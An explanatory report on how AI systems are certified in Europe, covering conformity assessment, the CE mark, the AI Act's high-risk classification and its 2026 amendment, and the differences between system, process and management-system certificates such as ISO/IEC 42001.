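# Certifying trustworthy AI systems: what a certificate can attest to and what evidence it needs

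## What certification is and how Europe organises it

An AI system is certified when an independent third party confirms in writing, usually for a limited time, that it meets stated requirements. These may concern how often the system errs, whether it treats groups of people alike, what its maker discloses about it, or whether its use is lawful. The word "certification" is also used for certificates about how a developer built a system or how an organisation manages its AI work. Europe has long checked lifts, toys and medical devices against stated requirements, and since 2019 German and European institutions have been trying to extend that practice to software that learns from data. As of autumn 2026 the law is in place, but most of the technical standards meant to support it are not.

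### Certificates, seals, approvals and bans

Certification is part of conformity assessment, which EU law defines as demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the German national accreditation body, takes this definition from a 2008 regulation.

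The definition does not specify who does the demonstrating. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, November 2020), a white paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's expert platform for AI, distinguishes three cases. A firm that tests its own CV-sorting tool against a list of requirements carries out a first-party assessment. An employer that tests the tool before buying it carries out a second-party assessment. A testing company with no stake in the sale carries out a third-party assessment, and only this can end in a certificate. The white paper ranks certification as the highest of the three levels. This is best read as a ranking of independence, since a maker with full access to the code and training data may well know more about the system than an outside examiner does. In all three cases, the result is only as demanding as the requirements, which a maker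 may have set for itself.

Several other arrangements resemble certification. In a voluntary commitment, a company or trade association declares that it will follow certain rules but is not legally bound to do so. A quality seal is a label stating that a product has certain properties. Anyone may design and issue one, and the manufacturers in a sector usually choose the criteria themselves. Official approval is stricter. The law specifies the requirements a product must meet and requires an examination by a body commissioned by a public authority. One example is the type approval of new car models in Germany, which the testing organisation TÜV performs on behalf of the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The strictest option is for the state to prohibit a product or use, in which case no assessment is needed.

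Most certification is voluntary, and firms seek it to prove quality to customers. But a law can make it compulsory, as EU law does for some medical devices.

### The chain behind a certificate: a passenger lift

A lift passenger cannot inspect the brakes and has to rely on a chain of institutions, which begins with legislation. The EU's Lifts Directive of 2014 requires, among other things, devices that keep the car from falling freely. The directive leaves the details of these devices to a technical standard, EN 81-20, which specifies even the speed at which a governor must trigger the safety brakes.

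A standard of this kind is called a harmonised standard. According to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, describes standards as an aid that helps manufacturers document their compliance.

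A lift installer may not clear its own work alone. A notified body, which is an assessment body that a member state has officially designated for the task, must take part before the lift goes into service. Depending on the procedure the installer has chosen, the notified body inspects the finished lift or examines the installer's quality management system, the documented policies and responsibilities by which the firm keeps its lifts compliant. A certifier can therefore assess either the product or the organisation that makes it, and it is much harder to judge one from the other when the product is an AI system.

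Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers. In Germany this is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS). Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial for a given kind of work. Heesen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it runs for a limited period and includes a review of the certifier's own test catalogues. Once products are on sale, market surveillance authorities check them and can have unsafe ones withdrawn.

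Most EU product law has followed this pattern since 2008, under the New Legislative Framework. One of the framework's founding texts sets out eight assessment procedures, called modules A to H, which differ in how much they leave to the manufacturer and how much they require of an outside body. Lawmakers choose among them for each class of product. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the procedures vary so that riskier products get the protection they need without burdening the rest more than necessary.

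### The CE mark

The best-known product of this system is the CE mark (*Conformité Européenne*) on toys, chargers and bicycle helmets. It usually has no certificate behind it, though many people take it for one. By affixing the mark, the manufacturer confirms that the product meets EU requirements on health, safety and the environment. *Declaration of conformity and CE marking* (2023), from the German testing network DGUV Test, explains that most EU directives and regulations have the manufacturer carry out the assessment on its own responsibility. The mark looks the same whether the law requires no test or, as Danish Standards notes for products such as dangerous machines, requires testing by an independent body.

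It also refers to a single moment. According to the European Union's *CE marking* page, the manufacturer declares that the product complied with the rules when it entered the EU market. The mark has no expiry date, but the manufacturer must keep the declaration and the technical documentation up to date and retain them for at least ten years.

How much protection this gives is disputed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) called the system "not watertight" and warned consumers against reading the mark as a label of quality. At the time, authorities were withdrawing about 800 CE products a year from the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. Without the number of products on sale, that figure gives no failure rate, and it can be read as a sign that surveillance works. But it does establish that defective products reach the shops with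 the mark on them. The point carries over to AI, because high-risk AI systems, those the EU's AI Act subjects to a conformity assessment, will bear the same mark, in many cases on the strength of the provider's own assessment. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.)

### Why a lift is easier to certify than an AI system

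An engineer designs a lift's brake from known mechanics, and an inspector can test it by loading the car and triggering the brake. The developers of a neural network choose data and a training procedure, and the rules by which the network recognises a face or ranks a job applicant emerge as millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a design. An inspector therefore cannot compare a design with the requirements and has to test samples of the network's behaviour instead. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to establish whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in a hiring decision.

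In *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2019), Cremers, Englander and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne concluded that users cannot check AI systems themselves because the data sets are too large and the models too complex. They argued that an expert, neutral examination could provide the trust that users cannot form on their own. This is a good argument for having an examiner, but the examiner still has to deal with the same large data sets and complex models.

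Context also matters more for an AI system than for a lift, which does much the same job in an office as in a hospital. A text classifier that filters spam does little harm when it errs, but a similar classifier that sorts job applications can deprive people of their livelihood. Heesen and colleagues judge how critical a system is by its setting, not by its technical characteristics alone. A certificate would therefore mean very little unless it named the use it covers.

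A certificate stays the same, but the AI system and its surroundings can change. Some systems keep learning in operation, and Heesen and colleagues recommend recertifying these at regular intervals. Even a system that has stopped learning may perform worse once the people or documents it deals with no longer resemble its training data.

Certifiers already have experience with software. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs an IT security scheme under the Common Criteria, an international standard. A manufacturer applies to the office and commissions a laboratory that the office recognises, the laboratory evaluates the product, and the office issues the certificate if the product passes. The CertLab at Fraunhofer FOKUS has also accompanied such evaluations since 2010. In 2018 Malta set up an authority that certifies innovative technology, including AI, on a voluntary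 basis. The applicant submits a "blueprint" stating the system's purpose, functions and limits, and how it behaves when it meets unexpected input. Licensed auditors report whether the system works as described, whether it complies with the Maltese statute, and whether a person can step in when it malfunctions. The authority then decides whether to certify the system, and repeats the check periodically. The scheme is an ingenious answer to the lack of technical standards, but much of the certificate attests that the system does what its maker said it would, which is easy to achieve if the maker claims little.

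### What an AI certificate is meant to attest

Cremers and colleagues divide the subject into six fields so that a different kind of expert can examine each: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, safety, and reliability. Other lists from the period vary in length but overlap heavily with this one. Most of the aims these lists set for a certificate come down to four properties.

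Robustness means that a system keeps working correctly when its inputs differ from those its developers expected, whether because of noise, unusual cases or deliberate attack. Cremers and colleagues use the term reliability for a similar property. They treat it as a separate field from ordinary operational safety because complex models such as deep neural networks pose their own testing problems. Fairness means that the system does not unjustifiably disadvantage people, for instance because of their sex or origin. A system is transparent to the extent that the people who use it, are subject to it or audit it can find out its purpose, its limits and how it arrives at its results.

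The fourth, legal compliance, depends less on the software itself than on how it is used. A facial recognition pilot at Berlin's Südkreuz station, for example, drew criticism for making too many errors. Cremers and colleagues expected time and effort to fix that, but added that even a system that worked perfectly would leave open whether existing law permits such surveillance and whether society should want it.

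### From the first proposals to the amended AI Act

In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, proposed grading systems by criticality, meaning how likely a system is to do harm and how severe that harm could be. The grade was to guide how much regulation a system needs. The IAIS paper of the same year had the more practical aim of a certificate that accredited examiners could issue and that would let buyers compare systems from different vendors. Work with the BSI on a catalogue of tests was already under way, and Fraunhofer IAIS published its catalogue in 2021.

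The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed assessing high-risk applications before they reach the market. It also proposed a voluntary label for all other applications, with requirements that would bind anyone who chose to use it. The German government replied in June that two risk levels were too few. It also wanted repeated examinations of systems that continue to learn, and expiry dates for labels.

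Plattform Lernende Systeme published its two papers in the same year. The first, summarised in English in *Certification of AI Systems* (Heesen, 2020), set out what certification might achieve: legal security, interoperability, data protection, better products and more confidence among citizens, provided that over-regulation did not stifle innovation. These were expectations, because so few AI certificates existed. The second, a white paper published in November, widened the idea of criticality to include both the harm a system could do in its context of use and how far people can avoid or correct it. It also identified the main obstacle to certification, which was that hardly any recognised standards for AI were concrete enough to certify against. The engineering association IEEE, for example, had been working since 2016 on a series covering transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, but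 had finished only one standard, on effects on human well-being.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service. Its drafters built it on the New Legislative Framework, partly, according to Jacobs and colleagues, so that makers of regulated products such as medical devices would not need a second assessment for the AI inside. As a result, the conformity assessment for many high-risk systems is internal control, in which the provider assesses itself, rather than the examination by a neutral party hoped for in the earlier papers.

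The standards came late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for amending the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed an overhaul of standard-setting, meant to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years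 to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

The first of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk AI systems is now available, so the complaint of 2020 no longer fully holds. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard at the end of July, and the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October, which gives it the presumption of conformity. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system and sets out how to establish and maintain the procedures that keep its AI systems compliant. Following it gives a provider no presumption that any particular system is accurate or robust. As of October 2026, the other requested standards were still in development.

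## Deciding whether a system needs a certificate and who must issue it

Most AI systems need no certificate. In a 2020 white paper, Heesen and colleagues proposed a test of criticality to identify those that do. The AI Act instead relies on a list of uses and a reference to older product law. The two approaches identify many of the same systems but often differ on who should examine them.

### The criticality test

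One part of the test is the harm a system could do. Heesen and colleagues count danger to life, damage to the environment and violations of privacy or fair treatment. An assessor asks how severe the harm would probably be, how long it would last and whether anyone could contain it. The likelihood of harm depends partly on how widely the system is used, since even a rare error will eventually hurt someone if millions of people use the software. Connections to other systems make a system more critical if a fault can spread through them and become harder to undo, but less critical if the other systems have safeguards that catch its errors.

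The other factor is how well people can protect themselves. This depends on whether they can refuse to deal with the system, use a competitor's product that works differently, or configure the system, for instance by switching off a function, and whether they have the information they need to do so. The more a system does by itself, the fewer decisions remain with the people around it. An interface that is hard to follow or offers few choices also reduces their freedom.

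The greater the possible harm and the smaller people's freedom of action, the more critical the system and the stronger the case for regulating it. Heesen and colleagues reject calculating criticality by adding points for danger and subtracting them for an emergency stop. If a system can kill people, that threat still weighs heavily even when they have ample opportunity to intervene. Nor does more autonomy always make a system more critical. A robot vacuum cleaner that works unsupervised may be harmless, but it becomes more critical if it collects data about the household and passes them to the manufacturer. A well-secured robot that allows hardly any human intervention may be safer than a less autonomous one doing the same job.

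The examples are convincing, but they don't give the assessor a rule. Two competent people could grade the same facts differently, and a firm grading its own product has a reason to prefer the lower grade. Heesen and colleagues acknowledged that someone might have to work out criteria for separating the levels in each application, which would take detailed studies of many cases. They also said that the state should grade the use itself or decide who will if it wants to make certification or approval compulsory, and that companies should do the grading if certification is voluntary.

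### From spam filters to biometric identification

Heesen and colleagues derive several levels of regulation from the test. At the lowest level, spam filters and plagiarism detectors need no certificate, though their makers may adopt a code of conduct or let a customer check the product. At the next level, the state obliges manufacturers to agree on rules of their own or to submit to such customer checks. If that is too weak, an independent certificate becomes necessary, as for an algorithm that allocates university places. A state body should issue the certificate for AI that rates people's creditworthiness on behalf of companies with great market power. Self-driving cars need official approval. At the highest level, the state may restrict or prohibit a use, as it might with remote biometric identification, the recognition of people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

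Credit scoring fits the test well, though the white paper does not explain the grading of these examples. A wrong score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage. The applicant cannot configure the software, and changing banks does not help if a single agency supplies most lenders. This is presumably why market power appears in the example. A small lender's scoring tool might well be graded one level lower, because the people it rejects can go to another lender.

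### How the AI Act sorts systems

A system can enter the AI Act's high-risk class through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. These products include toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends, so the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes its own product.

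*Annex III* of the Act lists particular uses, such as deciding on admission to a university, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a score that helps a bank decide on a mortgage is high-risk, but software that only values the house offered as security is not. The page also lists as high-risk a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even though an official takes over from there, because the flag can delay or stop a payment. The Act is more lenient with banks, since its entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, as the leasing association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

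Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's view, this exemption covers software that translates a benefits application, or that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must still review them. It never covers systems that profile individuals, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show authorities the reasoning if they ask.

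Some of these boundaries may still change. The Commission opened a consultation on draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

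### Who assesses a high-risk system

Providers must use internal control in seven of the eight listed areas, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes the procedure, which is short. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks its design and development process.

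Biometric systems are the exception because their providers may have a choice of procedure. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that can replace them, may choose either internal control or assessment by a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Any other provider must use a notified body. Most of the standards are still missing, so no provider can yet use them to qualify for the choice.

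If the biometric system is meant for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities or for an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. The amendment made the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, including biometric systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission must, however, have notified bodies carry out these assessments on its behalf.

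Makers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law on that product, even when the system serves a listed use, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside body if they apply harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option only for manufacturers who also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. A toy maker that applies only toy standards therefore cannot skip the outside assessment. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people equally well, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited.

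### The new dates

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In its recitals, the European Union blames the postponement on late standards, delays to common specifications and guidance, and the slowness of member states in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements. Lawmakers feared that keeping the old dates would considerably raise the cost of compliance.

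According to Leaseurope, an earlier plan would have started the rules for listed uses some time after the standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The final law made that date the fixed start. Companies now know when the obligations begin, but they will have to meet them even if the standards are late again.

A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without an assessment under the Act. But providers and deployers (those who use a system) must make older systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

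### Where the white paper and the law part

The white paper's examples fare as follows under the amended Act.

| Example | Heesen and colleagues | AI Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No certificate | No assessment |
| Allocation of university places | Independent certificate | High-risk; provider assesses itself |
| Credit scoring | Certificate from a state body if the firm has great market power | High-risk; provider assesses itself |
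| Self-driving car | Official approval | Approval under vehicle law, which is to take up the AI requirements later |
| Remote biometric identification | Possible ban | Banned in part; permitted uses are high-risk and need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications |

The gap is widest for credit scoring. The Act is stricter than the white paper in one respect, because the firm's size makes no difference. A credit agency's system is high-risk even if another company uses the score to decide about a loan, a flat or a phone contract. Because such a system profiles people, it can hardly qualify for the exemption. Yet no outsider has to examine it before it goes into service. The lender provides a second check, since a deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the system, as Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur.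 Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) explains.

The Act also accepts that the stakes are high in university admission, but it leaves the assessment to the provider. In the white paper's other education example, Heesen and colleagues thought plagiarism detectors harmless enough to need no certificate. But the Act lists systems that monitor conduct in examinations, so a detector built for that purpose may count as high-risk.

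The white paper treated biometric identification as one case, but the Act divides it. The Act prohibits the police from using it to identify people in public spaces in real time, with narrow exceptions, and classes other permitted uses as high-risk. Some of these are fairly mild, such as software that finds public figures in a media archive by face or voice, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. While the standards are missing, such a tool will need a notified body, but a scoring system that decides whether a family gets a mortgage will not. Under the white paper's test, the mortgage system would surely face the stricter requirement.

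A market surveillance authority examines biometric systems for police and migration authorities, which is the closest thing to the state certificate that Heesen and colleagues wanted. But here one public body checks a system meant for another, and the private firms with market power are not covered.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Lawmakers gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, they considered it important to develop outside assessment for high-risk AI. But existing certifiers were experienced in product safety, and the risks here were different, so lawmakers thought it right to limit outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", for systems that are not part of a product.

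The argument has some force, because someone who knows how to test a pressure vessel does not necessarily know how to test whether an algorithm treats job applicants fairly. If providers of recruitment tools, exam graders and credit scores had to use an outside body, they would also all need the same few examiners at about the same time, and any provider that could not get an appointment would have to stay off the market. Slow preparation of the assessment arrangements had already helped to delay the Act, even though only biometric systems and regulated products may need an outside body.

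Cost is the other main argument. Heesen and colleagues warned that certification can keep start-ups and smaller firms out of a market, and that competitors might switch to technology that needs no certificate. The amendment has since made compliance cheaper for small firms. They may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and, if they are independent of larger groups, may simplify how they meet parts of the quality management requirements. The amendment did not lower the cost of an outside examination for them.

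A provider that assesses itself carelessly also takes a legal risk. Authorities can demand its documentation and impose penalties, and Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability. But these sanctions work mainly after someone has noticed that something went wrong, and a rejected borrower will seldom know that the software was at fault.

The main weakness of the lawmakers' reasoning is that a shortage of competent certifiers doesn't make a system, such as one that scores credit, any less harmful or easier to avoid. The shortage may justify a slow start, and the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But the Act sets no date for doing so. Waiting for certifiers to gain experience with these systems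 is also somewhat circular, because nobody is obliged to bring the systems to them.

Jacobs and colleagues object to internal control because the provider assesses its quality management system only once, and no outsider later checks whether it follows its own rules. They consider this a serious gap for systems that keep learning or whose workings nobody can understand, because it takes time to see how the provider handles unexpected behaviour. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since it defines the system's purpose, decides whether an exemption applies and judges whether the system complies. It could repeat an honest mistake at each step, or use any of the three to avoid scrutiny.

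Outside assessment does not remove conflicts of interest altogether. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have objected to notified bodies being private firms under contract to the providers they assess. Even so, a notified body has less at stake in a product's launch than the company that developed it.

On balance, the shortage of examiners is a good reason not to require outside assessment for every listed use in December 2027, but a much weaker reason to exempt every use except biometrics. The white paper's reference to market power suggests starting with dominant providers, such as large credit agencies. A few of these agencies can affect a great many people, so examining them first would take relatively little of the certifiers' time. Meanwhile, any provider can commission a certificate voluntarily, and a bank choosing between two scoring systems would have good reason to ask for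 one.

### Gaps in the classification

Some dangerous systems are never classed as high-risk. For products, the class depends on whether older product law requires an outside assessment, and most of that law was written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its class. They wrote their article when the amendment was still a Commission proposal, and the final text has made some of their criticisms outdated.

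Jacobs and colleagues consider the gap for custom-made medical devices the most urgent. EU law normally requires an outside body to assess devices in the higher risk classes, but it exempts custom-made devices other than implants in class III, the highest class. The AI Act classifies a device's AI as high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment, so the AI in most custom-made devices is also exempt from all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One example they give is custom-made software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, where an error could kill the patient. They think lawmakers probably did not intend this gap.

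The final regulation leaves this gap open. It contains nothing on custom-made devices and keeps the condition that causes the problem. It also adds an exception for products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It is hard to judge how many AI systems fall into the gap. Medical device law reserves the term "custom-made" for devices made to a written prescription for a particular patient, so a diagnostic program sold to hundreds of hospitals would not qualify. The number may grow if AI makes it cheaper to tailor devices to individuals.

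The final text largely supports Jacobs and colleagues' view that the AI in a product can be high-risk even if the product's maker can avoid using an outside body by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act seemed to exclude such AI from the high-risk class, because outside assessment was not strictly necessary, but they argued that the Act has a special rule for the makers of exactly these products. Under the amended Article 43, high-risk classification does not affect a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure, which makes sense only if such products can be high-risk. Some toys and boats therefore fall under the AI requirements, but their makers may be able to assess them themselves once suitable standards exist.

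Jacobs and colleagues also found that some product procedures covered the device but not the organisation behind it, and they feared that the Commission's proposal would do the opposite. The final Article 43 requires checks of both.

The final text changed the position of machinery most. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, machinery law already closed part of the gap by requiring an outside body to assess safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This requirement made the AI in such machines high-risk under the AI Act. The amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which already covered vehicles and aircraft. The Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but its requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicle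 law has no such deadline. The machinery rule also still has the limitation that Jacobs and colleagues noticed, so a safety system whose model stops learning before the machine is sold may still not count as high-risk.

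## Choosing what to certify: the system, its development or the organisation

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can apply for any of three certificates. For a system certificate, the certifier examines the software and confirms that it meets stated requirements in a stated use, such as shortlisting candidates for office jobs. For a process certificate, the certifier examines how the company developed the software and how employers introduce and operate it. For a management-system certificate, the certifier examines the company's general rules for its AI work and may hardly look at the ranking software. These certificates support very different conclusions, but a buyer who sees only "certified AI" on a website cannot tell which one the company holds.

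### What the certifier examines

Heesen and colleagues call the system certificate "product certification" and describe it as a neutral check that a product has the properties its maker has promised. The examiner looks at what the product does and how it works, ideally starting when the developers write the specification. The examination includes the algorithm, the training data, the design, the development tools and the system's effects on people, other technology and the environment. Examiners often have to combine several methods to cover all of this.

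The algorithm deserves attention even if it makes few mistakes, because its developers may have given it the wrong goal. Heesen and colleagues mention Facebook's news feed, which favours posts that people interact with and therefore ranks posts with negative emotions as more relevant. Similarly, a hiring tool trained to predict which applicants past recruiters invited to an interview may do this very well and still reproduce those recruiters' prejudices.

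The examiner also checks whether the training data are complete, representative and traceable. But Heesen and colleagues advise against relying on the data alone, since developers can build a poor system from good data, or an acceptable one from worse data if they prepare it carefully. They also want examiners to test the whole system as well as its components, because components that work separately can interact in unexpected ways.

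A reader can infer from a system certificate that the version examined had the stated properties in the stated use, within the limits of the tests. This conclusion is limited, but it concerns the software that will score the applicants.

For a process certificate, the examiner asks how the developers built the AI into the larger system, which safety standards they followed, how they involved future users and which quality criteria guided their decisions. The examiner can check, for example, whether they followed ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. The certificate can also cover how a business introduces, operates and maintains the system, so for a hiring tool, some of the evidence may have to come from the employer who uses it rather than the company that made it. Heesen and colleagues add that the maker or operator could sometimes do this examination itself,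 but the result would be a self-assessment, not a certificate.

Heesen and colleagues consider process certificates especially useful after a malfunction, when they can help settle who is responsible and liable. They also expect well-run processes to prevent malfunctions and so lead to better products. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the size of the effect, which largely determines how valuable a process certificate is to a buyer.

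Suppose that 100 makers of hiring tools have sound procedures against discrimination and 100 have none, and that each makes one tool. Ten tools from the first group discriminate, as do 30 from the second. An employer who picks a tool at random has a 20 per cent risk of buying a discriminatory one. Requiring a process certificate cuts that risk to 10 per cent, which is worthwhile, but the employer still can't tell from the certificate whether a particular tool is one of the 10 that discriminate.

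Under the same assumptions, an examiner can also infer something about the process from a test of the system. Of the 40 discriminatory tools, 30 come from makers without procedures, so an examiner who finds discrimination can be 75 per cent sure that the maker lacks them. A fair tool is much weaker evidence that its maker has procedures, because only 90 of the 160 fair tools, or 56 per cent, come from makers that do.

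### The same criteria, put in two ways

Heesen and colleagues list six minimum criteria that every certifier should check, with separate questions for the system and for the process. The table gives shortened versions of the main questions.

| Criterion | Question about the system | Question about the process |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the system treat people fairly and without discrimination? | Does the firm have internal procedures and controls to prevent discrimination? |
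| Transparency | Can people trace and check the system's decisions? | Did someone monitor the whole development, and is there a procedure for keeping decisions traceable? |
| Safety and reliability | Does the system work as intended, and can someone stop it safely? | Did the developers take measures to make it safe? |
| Side effects | Does the system avoid or minimise unintended harm? | Did the developers systematically assess what harm could occur? |
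| Privacy | Does the system use as little personal data as possible? | Does the firm have internal procedures and controls to protect privacy? |
| Self-determination | Do people know that they are dealing with AI and what choices they have? | Does the firm have internal procedures to keep its staff aware of people's right to decide for themselves? |

The two fairness questions require different work. To answer the one about the system, an examiner has to look at its inputs and results. Heesen and colleagues suggest checking whether the input data contain discriminatory features and whether the predictions are well calibrated. If a hiring tool gives a group of applicants a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well, about 70 per cent of them should do so. To answer the question about the process, the examiner can read the firm's manual, inspect its records and interview its staff. A firm with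 excellent procedures may still sell a tool that rejects qualified women, and a firm with no procedures may sell one that treats everyone fairly.

For fairness, privacy and self-determination, the process question is only whether procedures exist, so a firm could pass with written procedures that its staff never use. A stricter auditor would ask for proof that staff had applied the procedures to this particular tool, and would ask what they did when a test went badly.

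Process questions are usually cheaper to answer, and they can bring out facts that no test of the finished software would reveal, such as whether future users took part in the design or whether the developers thought about side effects at all. Good development records may also point to a risk that testing alone would miss.

### What the white paper recommended

Heesen and colleagues recommend either a system certificate or a mix of system and process certificates. They see no reason to change what gets certified just because a product contains AI. If certifiers have always examined a car's steering components as products, they should examine an AI steering component as a product too. Only the properties they examine, and perhaps the criteria, should change.

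In the mixed form, the certifier examines the development process as it happens, and the finished product then has to meet less demanding requirements. This makes sense where the certifier has watched the developers run their tests and does not need to repeat them. It would be risky if it meant fewer tests of how the finished system behaves, and Heesen and colleagues do not specify which checks a certifier could drop.

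They also point out that a process certificate remains valid when the system changes, because the process does not depend on those changes. This is convenient for frequently updated software, but a certificate that no change to the system can affect cannot be very strong evidence about the system.

Heesen and colleagues are more doubtful about certifying people and companies. Developers could take special courses and receive a certificate that they know the risks and the correct procedures. This would fit with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which requires producers to make sure their staff are sufficiently qualified. But it is disputed whether the benefit would justify the cost. Heesen and colleagues consider certifying manufacturers often impracticable and would have them rated instead. They do not explain why at length, but one reason may be that the same company can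 make a harmless spam filter and a risky credit-scoring system, with different teams working to different standards.

Still, they wanted company processes to become an important part of certification, but not all of it. They pointed to the voluntary AI codes at Bosch, SAP and Telekom and suggested that companies might appoint an officer to monitor compliance, much as they already do for data protection. Testing organisations such as TÜV, or financial auditors, could then certify the processes. This is slightly at odds with their doubts about certifying manufacturers. The two positions are compatible only if the certificate covers specified procedures rather than the company as a whole.

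### ISO/IEC 42001

The market has since moved towards certifying organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should set up, run and continually improve a management system for AI. In outline, the organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. Certification bodies already offer certificates under the standard.

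An auditor who visits the maker of a hiring tool would check whether the company has assessed the risk of discrimination, whether someone is responsible for dealing with it, and whether the records show that they did. The auditor may well examine the hiring tool to see how the rules work in practice. But the standard sets no pass mark for the tool, such as a maximum error rate or a limit on how far the results for men and women may differ. A company could follow the standard faithfully and still underestimate a risk and sell a discriminatory product. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer has to check whether the certificate extends to the team that built the product.

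Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, also describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. They conclude that a certificate under it does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 also does not give a provider the presumption of conformity, even for its quality management system. For that, the provider needs a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, and the one written for quality management is EN 18286. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the October 2025 draft turned Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, into concrete controls that organisations can implement and audit. The controls cover governance, documentation, the system's life cycle and the evidence a provider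 must keep. A provider that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done some of this work. But under either standard, the provider must show separately that the hiring tool meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight.

A management-system certificate gives a buyer some assurance that the vendor knows which AI systems it has sold and that a complaint will reach someone responsible for dealing with it, but it is not a test result. A company with dozens of small AI products may be unable to afford any other kind of certificate.

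### Why the certifier needs to look at both

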